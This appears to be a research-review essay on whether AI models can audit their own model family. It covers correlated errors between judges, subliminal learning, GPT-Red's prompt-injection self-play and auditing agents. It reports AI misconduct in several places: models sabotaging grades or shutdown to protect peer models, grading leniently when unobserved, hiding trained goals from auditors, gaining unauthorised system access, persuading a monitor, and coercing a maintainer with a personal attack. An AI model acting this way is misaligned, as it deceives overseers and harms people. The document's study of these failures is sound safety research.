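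*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity between models beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Its measure builds on an older one, *error consistency*. Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they should both be right on 81 questions and both be wrong on one, for 82 matches. If they are instead both wrong on four, they are both right on 84, for 88 matches. That is six more than expected, out of a possible 18 more, so their error consistency is 6 ÷ 18, or 0.33.

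The new measure treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its top choice, so two models that narrowly prefer different options still count as similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The models date from 2024 or earlier. Errors in a benchmark's answer key could contribute to the trend, because two strong models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong.

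Nine AI judges marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%.

### Why another family changes so little

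Gorbett and colleagues measured what a tester gains by pairing models from different families. They gave 15 open models from five families a fixed set of true and false claims. For this comparison, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell whether a claim was true. They did not use the models' written answers. The table shows the averages for two kinds of probe.

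| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both kinds of probe, but false agreement barely changed, and with logistic probes it rose slightly. This can happen when the new model accepts more false claims, which offsets some of the benefit of lower correlation. For example, if two related models each accept 20% of false claims and their error correlation is 0.36, chance contributes 4.0 points of false agreement and correlation contributes 5.8, for a total of 9.8%. Replacing one with an equally accurate model from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, reduces the contribution from correlation to 4.2 points and the total to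 8.2%. If the new model accepts 23% of false claims, the total rises to 9.0%.

Something similar happened in the real data. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, appeared only in mixed pairs. Leaving them out removed the difference in accuracy. Even then, false agreement fell by only 0.9 points with mass-mean probes and stayed at 8.4% with logistic probes.

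In the example, halving both error rates would reduce false agreement to 4.2%, nearly as low as the 4.0% that would remain without the correlation. Individual pairs in the study ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a tester would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

Mixing model families may help accurate judges more than these results suggest. The probes wrongly accepted about a fifth of false claims, which made the chance term large. When both judges have low error rates, that term almost vanishes, and false agreement falls nearly in proportion to the correlation. If two judges each miss 2% of failures, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of failures that both miss from 0.75% to 0.55%, a cut of about a quarter.

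Leniency can also force errors to overlap. If two judges each miss 60% of failures, at least 20% of failures must get past both, even if the judges come from different model families. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no answers, false agreement was 30%, largely because the models said yes too readily. It fell to about 13% when the researchers lowered the models' rate of yes answers to match that of the mass-mean probes.

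Models from different families can make more similar errors than models from the same family, as happened in one fact-checking study. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, gave several AI judges the same 300 claims with the same evidence. Error consistency was 0.78 between a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size, but only 0.52 between that Qwen model and a 9-billion-parameter one. The larger Qwen model and Gemma were both wrong on 124 claims, and they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of these.

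Both larger models tended to answer that there was not enough information. One claim named two men who went to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the evidence described the crime and the sentence but did not name the men. The small Qwen model called the claim supported, while the larger two answered "not enough information." The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, so some of these shared errors may come from reading the same instruction strictly. A safety rubric could likewise lead judges from any model family to make the same errors.

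Pavlíček and colleagues also tried a procedure in which some models quote evidence for or against a claim and another model checks the quotations. The results became more independent of the larger Qwen judge when the small Qwen model replaced the larger one as checker, but not when Gemma did. The small Qwen checker's results also improved that judge's verdicts the most, but the improved verdicts were right on 186 claims, the same number the small Qwen model got right alone.

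### Shared faults or hard questions

Two models can make correlated errors simply because some questions are hard. In a hypothetical test with 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, two models always answer the easy ones correctly, and each has a 50% chance of failing each hard one, independently of the other. On average, each model is wrong on 10% of the test, and both are wrong on the same 5%. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on only 1%. Their error correlation is 0.44, even though they share only a difficulty with the same 20 questions.

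Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a method from educational testing, which assumes that

chance of a right answer = σ(aθ + d).

Here θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When the researchers let d vary between questions, most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

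This does not settle the matter, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If every model in the pool has the same blind spot, the questions that expose it look hard, and the method does not detect the blind spot. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models did not seem correlated, but a correlation between them appeared as the researchers added other companies' models to the pool. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, and they conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

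A missed failure does the same damage whether the judges share a fault or the case is hard for everybody, but the cause matters when choosing a remedy. A careful person can catch a failure that is hard to spot only for language models, but may do no better than the models on one that is hard for everybody.

Difficulty is an even bigger problem in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Spiro compares this with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and describes the three models as a single oracle with noise.

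That conclusion is too strong, because every forecaster's error on an event depends partly on the same outcome. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 30% and 70% for each event. Their forecasts are unrelated, yet the correlation between their errors is 0.86. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

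The studies differ in what they correct for.

| Study | Accuracy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Main measure counts only questions both models got wrong | Not handled, which they acknowledge |
| Goel and colleagues | Subtract the agreement that accuracy predicts | Checked separately; similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Separate error rates from correlation | Not handled; they suggest it explains why family matters so little |
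| Pavlíček and colleagues | Subtract the agreement that accuracy predicts | Not handled, though all judges read the same evidence |
| Spiro | Not handled | Not handled |
| Jo and colleagues | Estimate each model's ability | Estimate each question's difficulty from the models' answers |

Correlations between pairs of models also cannot show how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three judges each miss half of the failures, and no two judges' errors are correlated. If the judges err independently, all three miss 12.5% of the failures. But if the third judge misses a failure exactly when only one of the other two does, all three never miss the same failure, even though the errors of any two judges are still uncorrelated.

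Whether there are questions that every model gets wrong seems to depend on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that every model tested failed the same 5.2% of questions on a mathematics benchmark, though faulty answer keys could account for some of these. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right.

### Possible causes

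None of these studies uses experiments to separate the causes of shared errors. Goel and colleagues give only a preliminary analysis of the causes, and Spiro lists several possible ones without testing them.

Overlapping web text is one likely cause of shared errors. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) reports that four models from competing developers made similar errors when asked about the features of 300 writing systems. Their accuracy varied, but they attributed the same features too often or too rarely, and by nearly the same amounts. Few texts describe a rare script, so the developers probably collected the same ones. The same could be true of texts about Ghanaian taboos or Nigerian Pidgin, in which case using another company's model to generate tests would add no knowledge of them.

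Some of the errors in that text are human errors. Spiro found that the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT's release followed a similar pattern to the models' errors across five subject areas, with a correlation of 0.87. Five areas are too few to rule out chance.

Developers also train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on mistakes as well as style. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Models developed independently are very unlikely to agree this closely, but the figure does not show how these two are linked.

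Similar preference training, in which developers reward the answers that people like, may also make models' errors more alike. Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable, and that this trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. They also studied models with a different internal design and concluded that changing the design may not be enough to make errors more diverse.

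### Judging the same way and inventing the same tests

All of these measurements used existing questions or claims, whereas a generator has to invent the test. Two models that misjudge the same answers do not necessarily overlook the same scenarios. For example, the three generators that Zhang and colleagues used favoured different topics, and the models that wrote Bloom's political questions slanted them in different directions.

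The closest evidence that different models overlook the same possibilities comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave models 100 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. Software scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical text. The average score for pairs of different models was between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

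Random pairs of answers to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but such pairs don't share a subject. For a fairer comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar pairs of models in the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues still found an effect, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, but that comparison used repeated answers from the same model, so it is weaker evidence about models from different companies.

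Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% compared time to a river. In the original study's answers, the share was 90.2%. The remaining answers contained many rarer ideas, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. If generators write tests in the same way, most flattery tests from any company's models would feature someone like the novelist, and only a few would feature the company founder.

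Asking models for something other than the metaphor most models would choose lowered the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

It is also unclear whether people would do better, because comparing time to a river is one of the oldest metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but did not use them for comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

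## Whether a model family can find its own failures

Shared errors make a model more likely to miss the failures of another model in its family, but it may still find them. A safety test has several steps, and people or software can do some of them.

### The argument that a family cannot test itself

To report a failure, a tester has to think of a situation that brings it out, produce that situation convincingly, and see the target's response as a failure. This means that

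chance of a report = chance of thinking of the situation × chance of producing the failure × chance of recognising it,

where each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

Suppose a chatbot flatters company founders about their business plans. An unrelated tester has a 50% chance of writing a scenario with a business plan, an 80% chance of running it well enough to draw out the flattery, and a 90% chance of scoring the reply as flattery, so its chance of reporting the failure is 36%. A tester from the chatbot's own family might write and run the scenario just as well but, like the chatbot, treat flattery as ordinary courtesy. If it scores the reply as flattery only 10% of the time, its chance of reporting the failure falls to 4%.

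Repeating a test can help more with gaps in what the generator writes than with errors in how the judge grades. A generator that rarely writes test cases about business plans may still produce one in a thousand attempts, but a judge that classifies lavish praise as politeness will probably make the same mistake in all thousand transcripts.

The argument that a model family can miss its own failures is strongest when one family writes, runs and judges a test without help, and weaker when people write the seed instructions or a program can check the result. It also assumes that models in the same family share the same failures.

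### Traits that pass between related models

Related models often share training text and safety training, so we can expect them to share some faults. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered a less obvious way that models can come to share faults, *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to the trait. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt stating that it loves owls, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else and use the rest to train a "student" that starts from the same base model. Afterwards, the student often names the owl as its favourite animal.

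*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small Qwen model. They found no transfer through numbers between models with different starting points. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) has since shown that some transfer can occur between unrelated models, but it is usually much weaker. The study used small open models called Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students trained on an ordinary model's numbers. The table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control did, and how much the probability of naming that animal typically rose in those students.

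| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The strength of the effect also depends on how the student is trained. When Feng and colleagues retrained all of a student's parameters on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured cats, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they used a common method that adjusts far fewer parameters, it did so 87% of the time.

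Subliminal learning matters for testing because developers often train new models on text that older ones wrote. An older model could pass on a fault that no content filter would catch, and the developer might then use that older model to audit the new one. But the experiments show only how related models come to share a trait, not whether sharing it stops one model from detecting it in another. A model with a preference for owls could probably still detect that preference in another model if asked to check for it.

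### A search that does not depend on the searcher's opinion

OpenAI's GPT-Red is strong evidence that a model family can find at least one kind of failure in itself. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) built it mainly to find *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an attacker plants in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page. They wanted to measure how well OpenAI's models resist these attacks and to use the attacks in training.

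GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through *self-play*, a method in which models improve by competing. In a typical round, a defending model works on an ordinary task, and GPT-Red may change one piece of the material the defender reads. GPT-Red earns a reward if the change has the intended effect on the defender's behavior, while the defender earns one if it resists and finishes its task. Both learn from the result, so the contest gets harder for each as the other improves.

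In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders, including its most robust earlier models. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, including GPT-5.5, the model it came from. On scenarios from a 2025 red-teaming competition, it succeeded far more often than the human competitors. It also got an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

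GPT-Red could learn to exploit a weakness in the defender even if it had the same weakness, because its reward did not depend on its own judgment of the result. In some of the training tasks, for example, the defender has to keep a PIN secret, and a program checks whether it did.

No simple program can check for flattery. When GPT-Red practised drawing out harmful answers, a rubric scored each answer by how close it was to the most harmful one possible, so the score depended on someone's definition of harm. The training setup also set GPT-Red's goals and where it could attack. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try. The outside signal therefore helps a tester produce and recognise failures much more than it helps the tester think of new kinds.

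OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red's success rate on the competition scenarios fell below 4%. That figure partly measures how well GPT-5.6 has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. The human competitors' attacks are a more independent check, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, although people attacking it today could adapt their methods. On especially strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, so GPT-Red could still find failures in it.

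### Recognising a fault without avoiding it

A model can sometimes recognise a mistake and make it anyway. OpenAI (2025) gives an example from its tests of Anthropic's models, in which Claude Opus 4 had to keep a password secret. When the user asked it to repeat all its instructions, Opus 4 described the request in its reasoning as a classic attempt at manipulation. It decided to reveal nothing, but wrote out the password while explaining why. A second copy of Opus 4 that read this transcript would probably spot the failure easily.

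Flattery may be harder to spot because the answer can be right by the model's own standards. If a model praises the retired teacher's novel because its standards put encouragement above accuracy, a related judge may accept the same reasoning. A model family is therefore likely to have more trouble recognizing failures caused by faulty standards than failures to meet those standards.

A model might also be better at finding failures in models from its own family. Perez and colleagues expected this in 2022 when they used Gopher to test Gopher, and some evidence suggests that weaknesses differ between models. In one test, OpenAI took conversations in which people had got around the instructions of particular models and replayed them to other models. The Claude models did better than OpenAI's o3, as OpenAI had expected, because the conversations targeted its own models. In an early GPT-Red experiment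 with nine defender models, attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

But GPT-Red learned these weaknesses by attacking each defender repeatedly, which a model from another company could also do. Sharing a model's weights does not seem to provide much insight by itself. In a control experiment from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), judges interpreted accounts written by a small Qwen model. After a correction for guessing, a judge with the same weights as the writer scored 51.5% on one task, compared with 73.3% for a DeepSeek model. The DeepSeek model is newer and probably more capable, so the result rules out a large advantage from shared weights but not a small one.

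### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can measure how many failures an auditor finds only if they know which failures are there. They usually arrange this by planting faults in a model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic describes three agents that it tested in this way:

- An *investigator* looked for the hidden goal of a model that researchers had trained to keep the goal secret. It succeeded in 13% of attempts. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.
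- An *evaluation agent* built tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A *red-teaming agent* held hundreds of conversations without knowing what to look for, and found seven out of ten planted behaviours. It also produced many merely suspicious transcripts, which a person had to review.

The agents did much better when someone had already named the fault, which suggests that thinking of the situation to test is often the hardest step. Pooling the findings of many investigators raised Anthropic's success rate from 13% to 42%. If their attempts were independent, four investigators would include at least one success 43% of the time, and ten would do so 75% of the time. Investigators that run on the same model may follow the same false leads, or the process that combines their findings may discard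 a correct answer. Anthropic reports that single investigators tended to fixate on their early ideas.

The investigator also relied on tools that few outside testers have. Searching the target's training data and examining its internal activity were key to finding the hidden goal. Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same hidden-goal model it used for the test, so the success rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

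An auditor from another family can also fail. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a Llama model trained to have the hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that had scored its training. For example, the model added film recommendations and needless decimal places because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded them. At first, Claude could get the model to reveal this goal in conversation. After the researchers trained the model to conceal the goal, Claude's success rate fell to nearly zero, even when they told Claude what the goal was.

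The Llama model kept adding film recommendations, although Claude could not get it to admit this. The researchers could still measure the habit because they knew which habits to count. A tester who already suspected it would not have needed an admission either.

### Why planted faults are an easier test

Circularity is a concern for faults that the auditor shares with the target, but a planted fault usually belongs only to the target. If researchers train a model to recommend bottled water at every opportunity, an ordinary auditor from any family will find that odd. Finding such a fault shows that the auditor can search for and recognise strange behaviour, but not that it can notice faults it considers normal. Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not be typical of those in real models.

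Bloom's test on ten model organisms has the same weakness, because the nine faults it distinguished from ordinary behaviour were mostly ones that the Claude models running the test did not have. The tenth, self-promotion, is more informative because the ordinary Claude model already had it, as Gupta and colleagues confirmed by reading the transcripts.

This result is evidence both for and against a model family's ability to find its own failures. Auditors are usually validated by comparing a flawed model with an ordinary one, which cannot reveal a fault that both have, and those shared faults are the ones that matter here. But Bloom gave the ordinary model high scores for self-promotion. Claude Opus 4.1 could therefore elicit and recognise a naturally occurring fault in its own family once a person had named the behaviour, although it might not have thought to test for it unprompted.

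In another example, Anthropic's red-teaming agent was testing Claude 4 when it found that some long conversations drift towards spiritual themes, a tendency Anthropic calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but it was very conspicuous, so finding it is only weak evidence that a Claude auditor would notice a subtle misjudgement it shared with the model it was testing.

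A commenter on Anthropic's post suggested a better experiment, in which models with a planted fault audit copies of themselves. Researchers could have an ordinary auditor and one with the fault test the same faulty model. If the ordinary auditor found the fault in 70% of runs and the faulty one in 30%, the difference would show how much sharing the fault reduces an auditor's chance of finding it. Researchers could use AuditBench (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) for this, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours such as excessive deference and hidden loyalties.

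### What other companies and governments found

Outside testers can also check a model family's tests of itself. If they regularly find serious failures that the developer missed, the developer probably has a blind spot. There is less reason to suspect one if they mostly find failures the developer already knew about.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were less resistant than o3 and o4-mini to *jailbreaks*, attempts to get round a model's safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they refused to answer up to 70% of questions. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions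 on making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

Little of this seems to have surprised OpenAI. It wrote that its own tests had already shown the strength of its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic found broadly matched problems it was working on, such as sycophancy. It did not publish its earlier figures beside Anthropic's, so readers have to rely on its account of what it knew. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1.

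The exchange helped most in coming up with situations to test. OpenAI said that Anthropic's tests covered some unusual subjects, including whistleblowing, bizarre behaviour, and "Spirituality & Gratitude". Anthropic may well have chosen the last because of what it had seen in Claude, in which case an oddity of one model family became a test for another. Outside testers also make mistakes. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models looked worse than o3 until OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's errors.

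In the summer of 2026, Anthropic ran simulations of serious misbehaviour on models from six developers, including its own Claude models (Anthropic, 2026). This gave the other five developers an outside check, but an outside check on Claude would need a test designed by another organisation.

Government testers have found many specific failures. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The time it needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. Developers already knew such methods existed, and OpenAI, for instance, calls robustness "far from solved". The institute found particular methods and measured how hard they were to find, but it did not discover a new kind of fault.

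In another case, a configuration error made a test of hacking ability impossible to solve. According to UK AISI, the model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. This set off a security alert, which does not depend on a model deciding that an action was wrong. The institute also uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but it treats the monitor's counts as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases.

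### Failures that developers had already recorded

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems while being tested on their hacking ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

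Anthropic's own tests had therefore already produced these failures. A mistake created the situation, so nobody had to think of it. The transcripts recorded what happened, but nobody recognized the failures until Anthropic went back and reviewed the transcripts.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic used an automated agent to search 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and that the agent missed a fourth incident. By the time Anthropic disclosed that incident in September, it had widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* adds that the September assessment contradicted Anthropic's July explanation, and that a model's reasoning had persuaded a monitor.

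A related monitor may find such reasoning especially convincing, but a monitor from any family could accept a plausible excuse. The agent could also have missed the fourth incident because of its instructions, not the model it ran on. Running another company's model on the same 141,000 transcripts, with the same instructions, would help separate these explanations.

Outside testers also found a failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for that test. Anthropic had already disclosed three cases of unauthorised access by then, so the institute found a new instance of a known problem. In its September assessment,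 Anthropic said that METR, an independent evaluator, would investigate the four incidents from Anthropic's tests, with access to further transcripts and to employees.

Ordinary use can expose failures too. Anthropic describes how a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. He could tell that something had gone wrong without a model judging the agent's behavior. Models had already attempted blackmail in laboratory experiments, so developers knew that models might try to coerce people, but not that this agent would.

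### An auditor that spares its relatives

An auditor model may miss failures it is trying to find, but it could also recognise a failure and hide it. If it expects that a bad report will lead its developer to shut down or retrain a related model, and it acts to prevent this, it could write easy tests or inflate the scores. Better instructions about what counts as a failure would not help, because the auditor would already recognise the failure.

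*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested whether models protect one another in this way. The researchers placed eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in scenarios at an imaginary company. In some, the model had to grade another model's work, which the researchers had designed to fail, and a failing grade would lead to that model's shutdown. In others, it managed the files or settings that controlled whether the other model survived. The researchers never asked it to protect the other model. They only described how well the two had worked together.

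All eight models sometimes protected the other model, for example by introducing errors into their reports, switching off the shutdown mechanism or copying the other model's files to another server. Rates were as high as 99%. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical reasons for marking wrong answers as correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly and refused to continue.

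Some models graded accurately when they believed that people were watching and leniently when they did not. An auditor might therefore find every planted fault in a trial that is obviously a test, then overlook faults in a real model. Validating an auditor on model organisms cannot rule out such deliberate leniency, even if its success rate is high.

These results do not show that models are loyal to their relatives, or even to other AI systems. In *Peer preservation in LLMs*, researchers repeated the experiments with five of the models and confirmed that they protected other models, especially those with a good record of cooperation. But when the researchers told four models that a low score would get a human employee fired, the models were about as lenient towards the employee as they had been towards another AI. A general reluctance to cause harm would explain this better than loyalty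 to other AI systems. Potter's team also lists role-play and imitation of training text as possible explanations.

The replication suggests that models often detect their own misbehaviour. In 99% of the transcripts in which Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning acknowledged that it was going against its instructions and gave a justification. GPT-4.1-mini classified these transcripts, so the figure depends on another model's judgement. Gemini 3 Flash's rates differed from the original results by more than 20 percentage points, and within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected other models less.

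Most safety judges receive far less information than the models in these scenarios. They see a transcript, usually without a history of cooperation or a warning that a low score will lead to a shutdown. Without these details, a judge lacks the most obvious reason to be lenient, although a capable model may still guess what a developer does with bad results.

Claude auditors have also reported unwelcome results about Claude, including the slight regression in Mythos 5.1. This would be unlikely if they always protected other Claude models, but they could still do so occasionally. To test for this, researchers could repeat the grading scenarios and vary only whether the other party is a model from the judge's family, a model from another family, or a person.

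## Combining tests from several generators

If a model family can overlook its own failures, an obvious remedy is to have several families write the tests. A second generator may cover subjects the first neglects, or write severe tests the first refuses to write. It adds less the more the two generators' gaps overlap.

### How far the gaps overlap

Suppose three generators each have no test for 30% of the ways a chatbot can fail. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of failure types if their gaps are independent, but 30% if the gaps coincide, because the second and third generators then add no coverage.

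Real gaps are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose every model misses the same 20% of failure types, and each generator independently misses one in eight of the rest. Each generator still misses 30% of all failure types. Two together miss 21.3%, three miss 20.2%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 20%.

The closest measurement comes from software security, where *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten small models search source code for 95 known vulnerabilities.

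| Search | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Best model, four runs | 65 |
| Four leading models, one run each (average) | 68 |
| All ten models, four runs each | 84 |

Running four models once each found only three more vulnerabilities than running the best model four times. Running the same model four times instead of once found 12 to 20 more, so trying again accounts for much of the benefit of a second search. Mixing models saved money. Twelve runs split among three cheap models found 70 vulnerabilities for $66, while four runs of the best model cost $128.

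All ten models missed the same 11 vulnerabilities, nine of them in C code. Each model missed between 32% and 60% of the 95 vulnerabilities tested. If their misses had been independent, the chance that all ten would miss even one of the same vulnerabilities would have been about 3%. Some of the overlap may come from hard cases rather than shared blind spots. The true overlap could also be larger, because an AI system originally discovered all 95 vulnerabilities, so the set contains none that AI systems always miss.

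Better information reduced the number of vulnerabilities that all ten models missed. That number fell from 16 to 11 when a model first wrote a briefing on what the software did and where an attacker could reach it, but the number of findings to review rose by a quarter.

Models also share habits when they write tests for software. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, studied 14,320 tests by four models. The tests covered true-or-false inputs more than 93% of the time, but missing values only 34.8% and negative numbers 23.8%. These are averages over the four models, so they don't show how often all four left out the same case. Human programmers also concentrate on ordinary inputs, so adding human-written tests might not close this gap.

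*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compares models with people on open-ended writing, which earlier studies had not done. It measures how similar in meaning two answers to the same prompt are, across 13 languages. The average similarity was 0.857 for two answers from one model, 0.750 for answers from two models and 0.657 for answers from two people. Compared with two answers from one model, using two models therefore lowered similarity about half as much as using two people.

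Developers cannot rely on models' own test scores to choose which models should generate tests. *BenchBench* (Zheng, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.37 between how well models design tests and how well they answer them.

### How Silencer combines tests

Yuan and colleagues, who traced self-bias to wrong labels, choice of subject and style, designed a method called Silencer to reduce all three. It has four steps:

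1. *Pool the topics.* Each generator lists attributes a question can have, such as its topic, and possible values, such as sports. It then reads every generator's list and merges the best entries into the one it will write from.
2. *Swap the wording.* A generator picked at random rewrites each question without changing its meaning.
3. *Correct the answer key.* All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it compares their answers and reasoning, then chooses the final label.
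4. *Weight the tests.* A program gives more weight to tests whose results agree with the combined results, and draws questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

The last step deals with a practical problem. Developers usually have no human-written test that would show which generator is most biased, so Silencer uses the combined test as a substitute. It starts with equal weights and repeats two calculations:

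average for model i = Σⱼ wⱼ × xᵢⱼ

new wⱼ = (max(0, rⱼ) + 0.000001) ÷ (sum of the same quantity over all tests)

wⱼ is the weight of test j, xᵢⱼ is model i's relative performance on that test, and rⱼ is the correlation between the models' scores on test j and their averages. The loop stops when the weights barely change.

The table works through one round with invented scores. Each model wrote the test with its own letter and does best on it.

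| | Test A | Test B | Test C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.10 |
| Model B | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.03 |
| Model C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Correlation with average | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.28 | |
| New weight | 50% | 36% | 14% | |

The second round uses these weights to calculate new averages, which depend less on test C. Test C therefore agrees with them even less, and its weight falls to 10%. If the loop continues, the weights settle at about 50% each for tests A and B and almost nothing for test C.

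Yuan and colleagues compared this rule with two others. One gave a model's test less weight the further the model's score on it exceeded that model's average, and the other gave more weight to tests by more accurate models. They then checked how closely each rule's weights followed the generators' real self-bias, measured with human-written tests. The correlation was 0.861 for weights based on agreement, 0.530 for estimated self-bias and 0.343 for accuracy.

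Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, Silencer raised the average correlation with human-written benchmarks from 0.655 to 0.833. It reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009 and used about 30% more tokens.

| Method | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| First three steps | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| First three steps, tests mixed equally | 0.022 | 0.922 |
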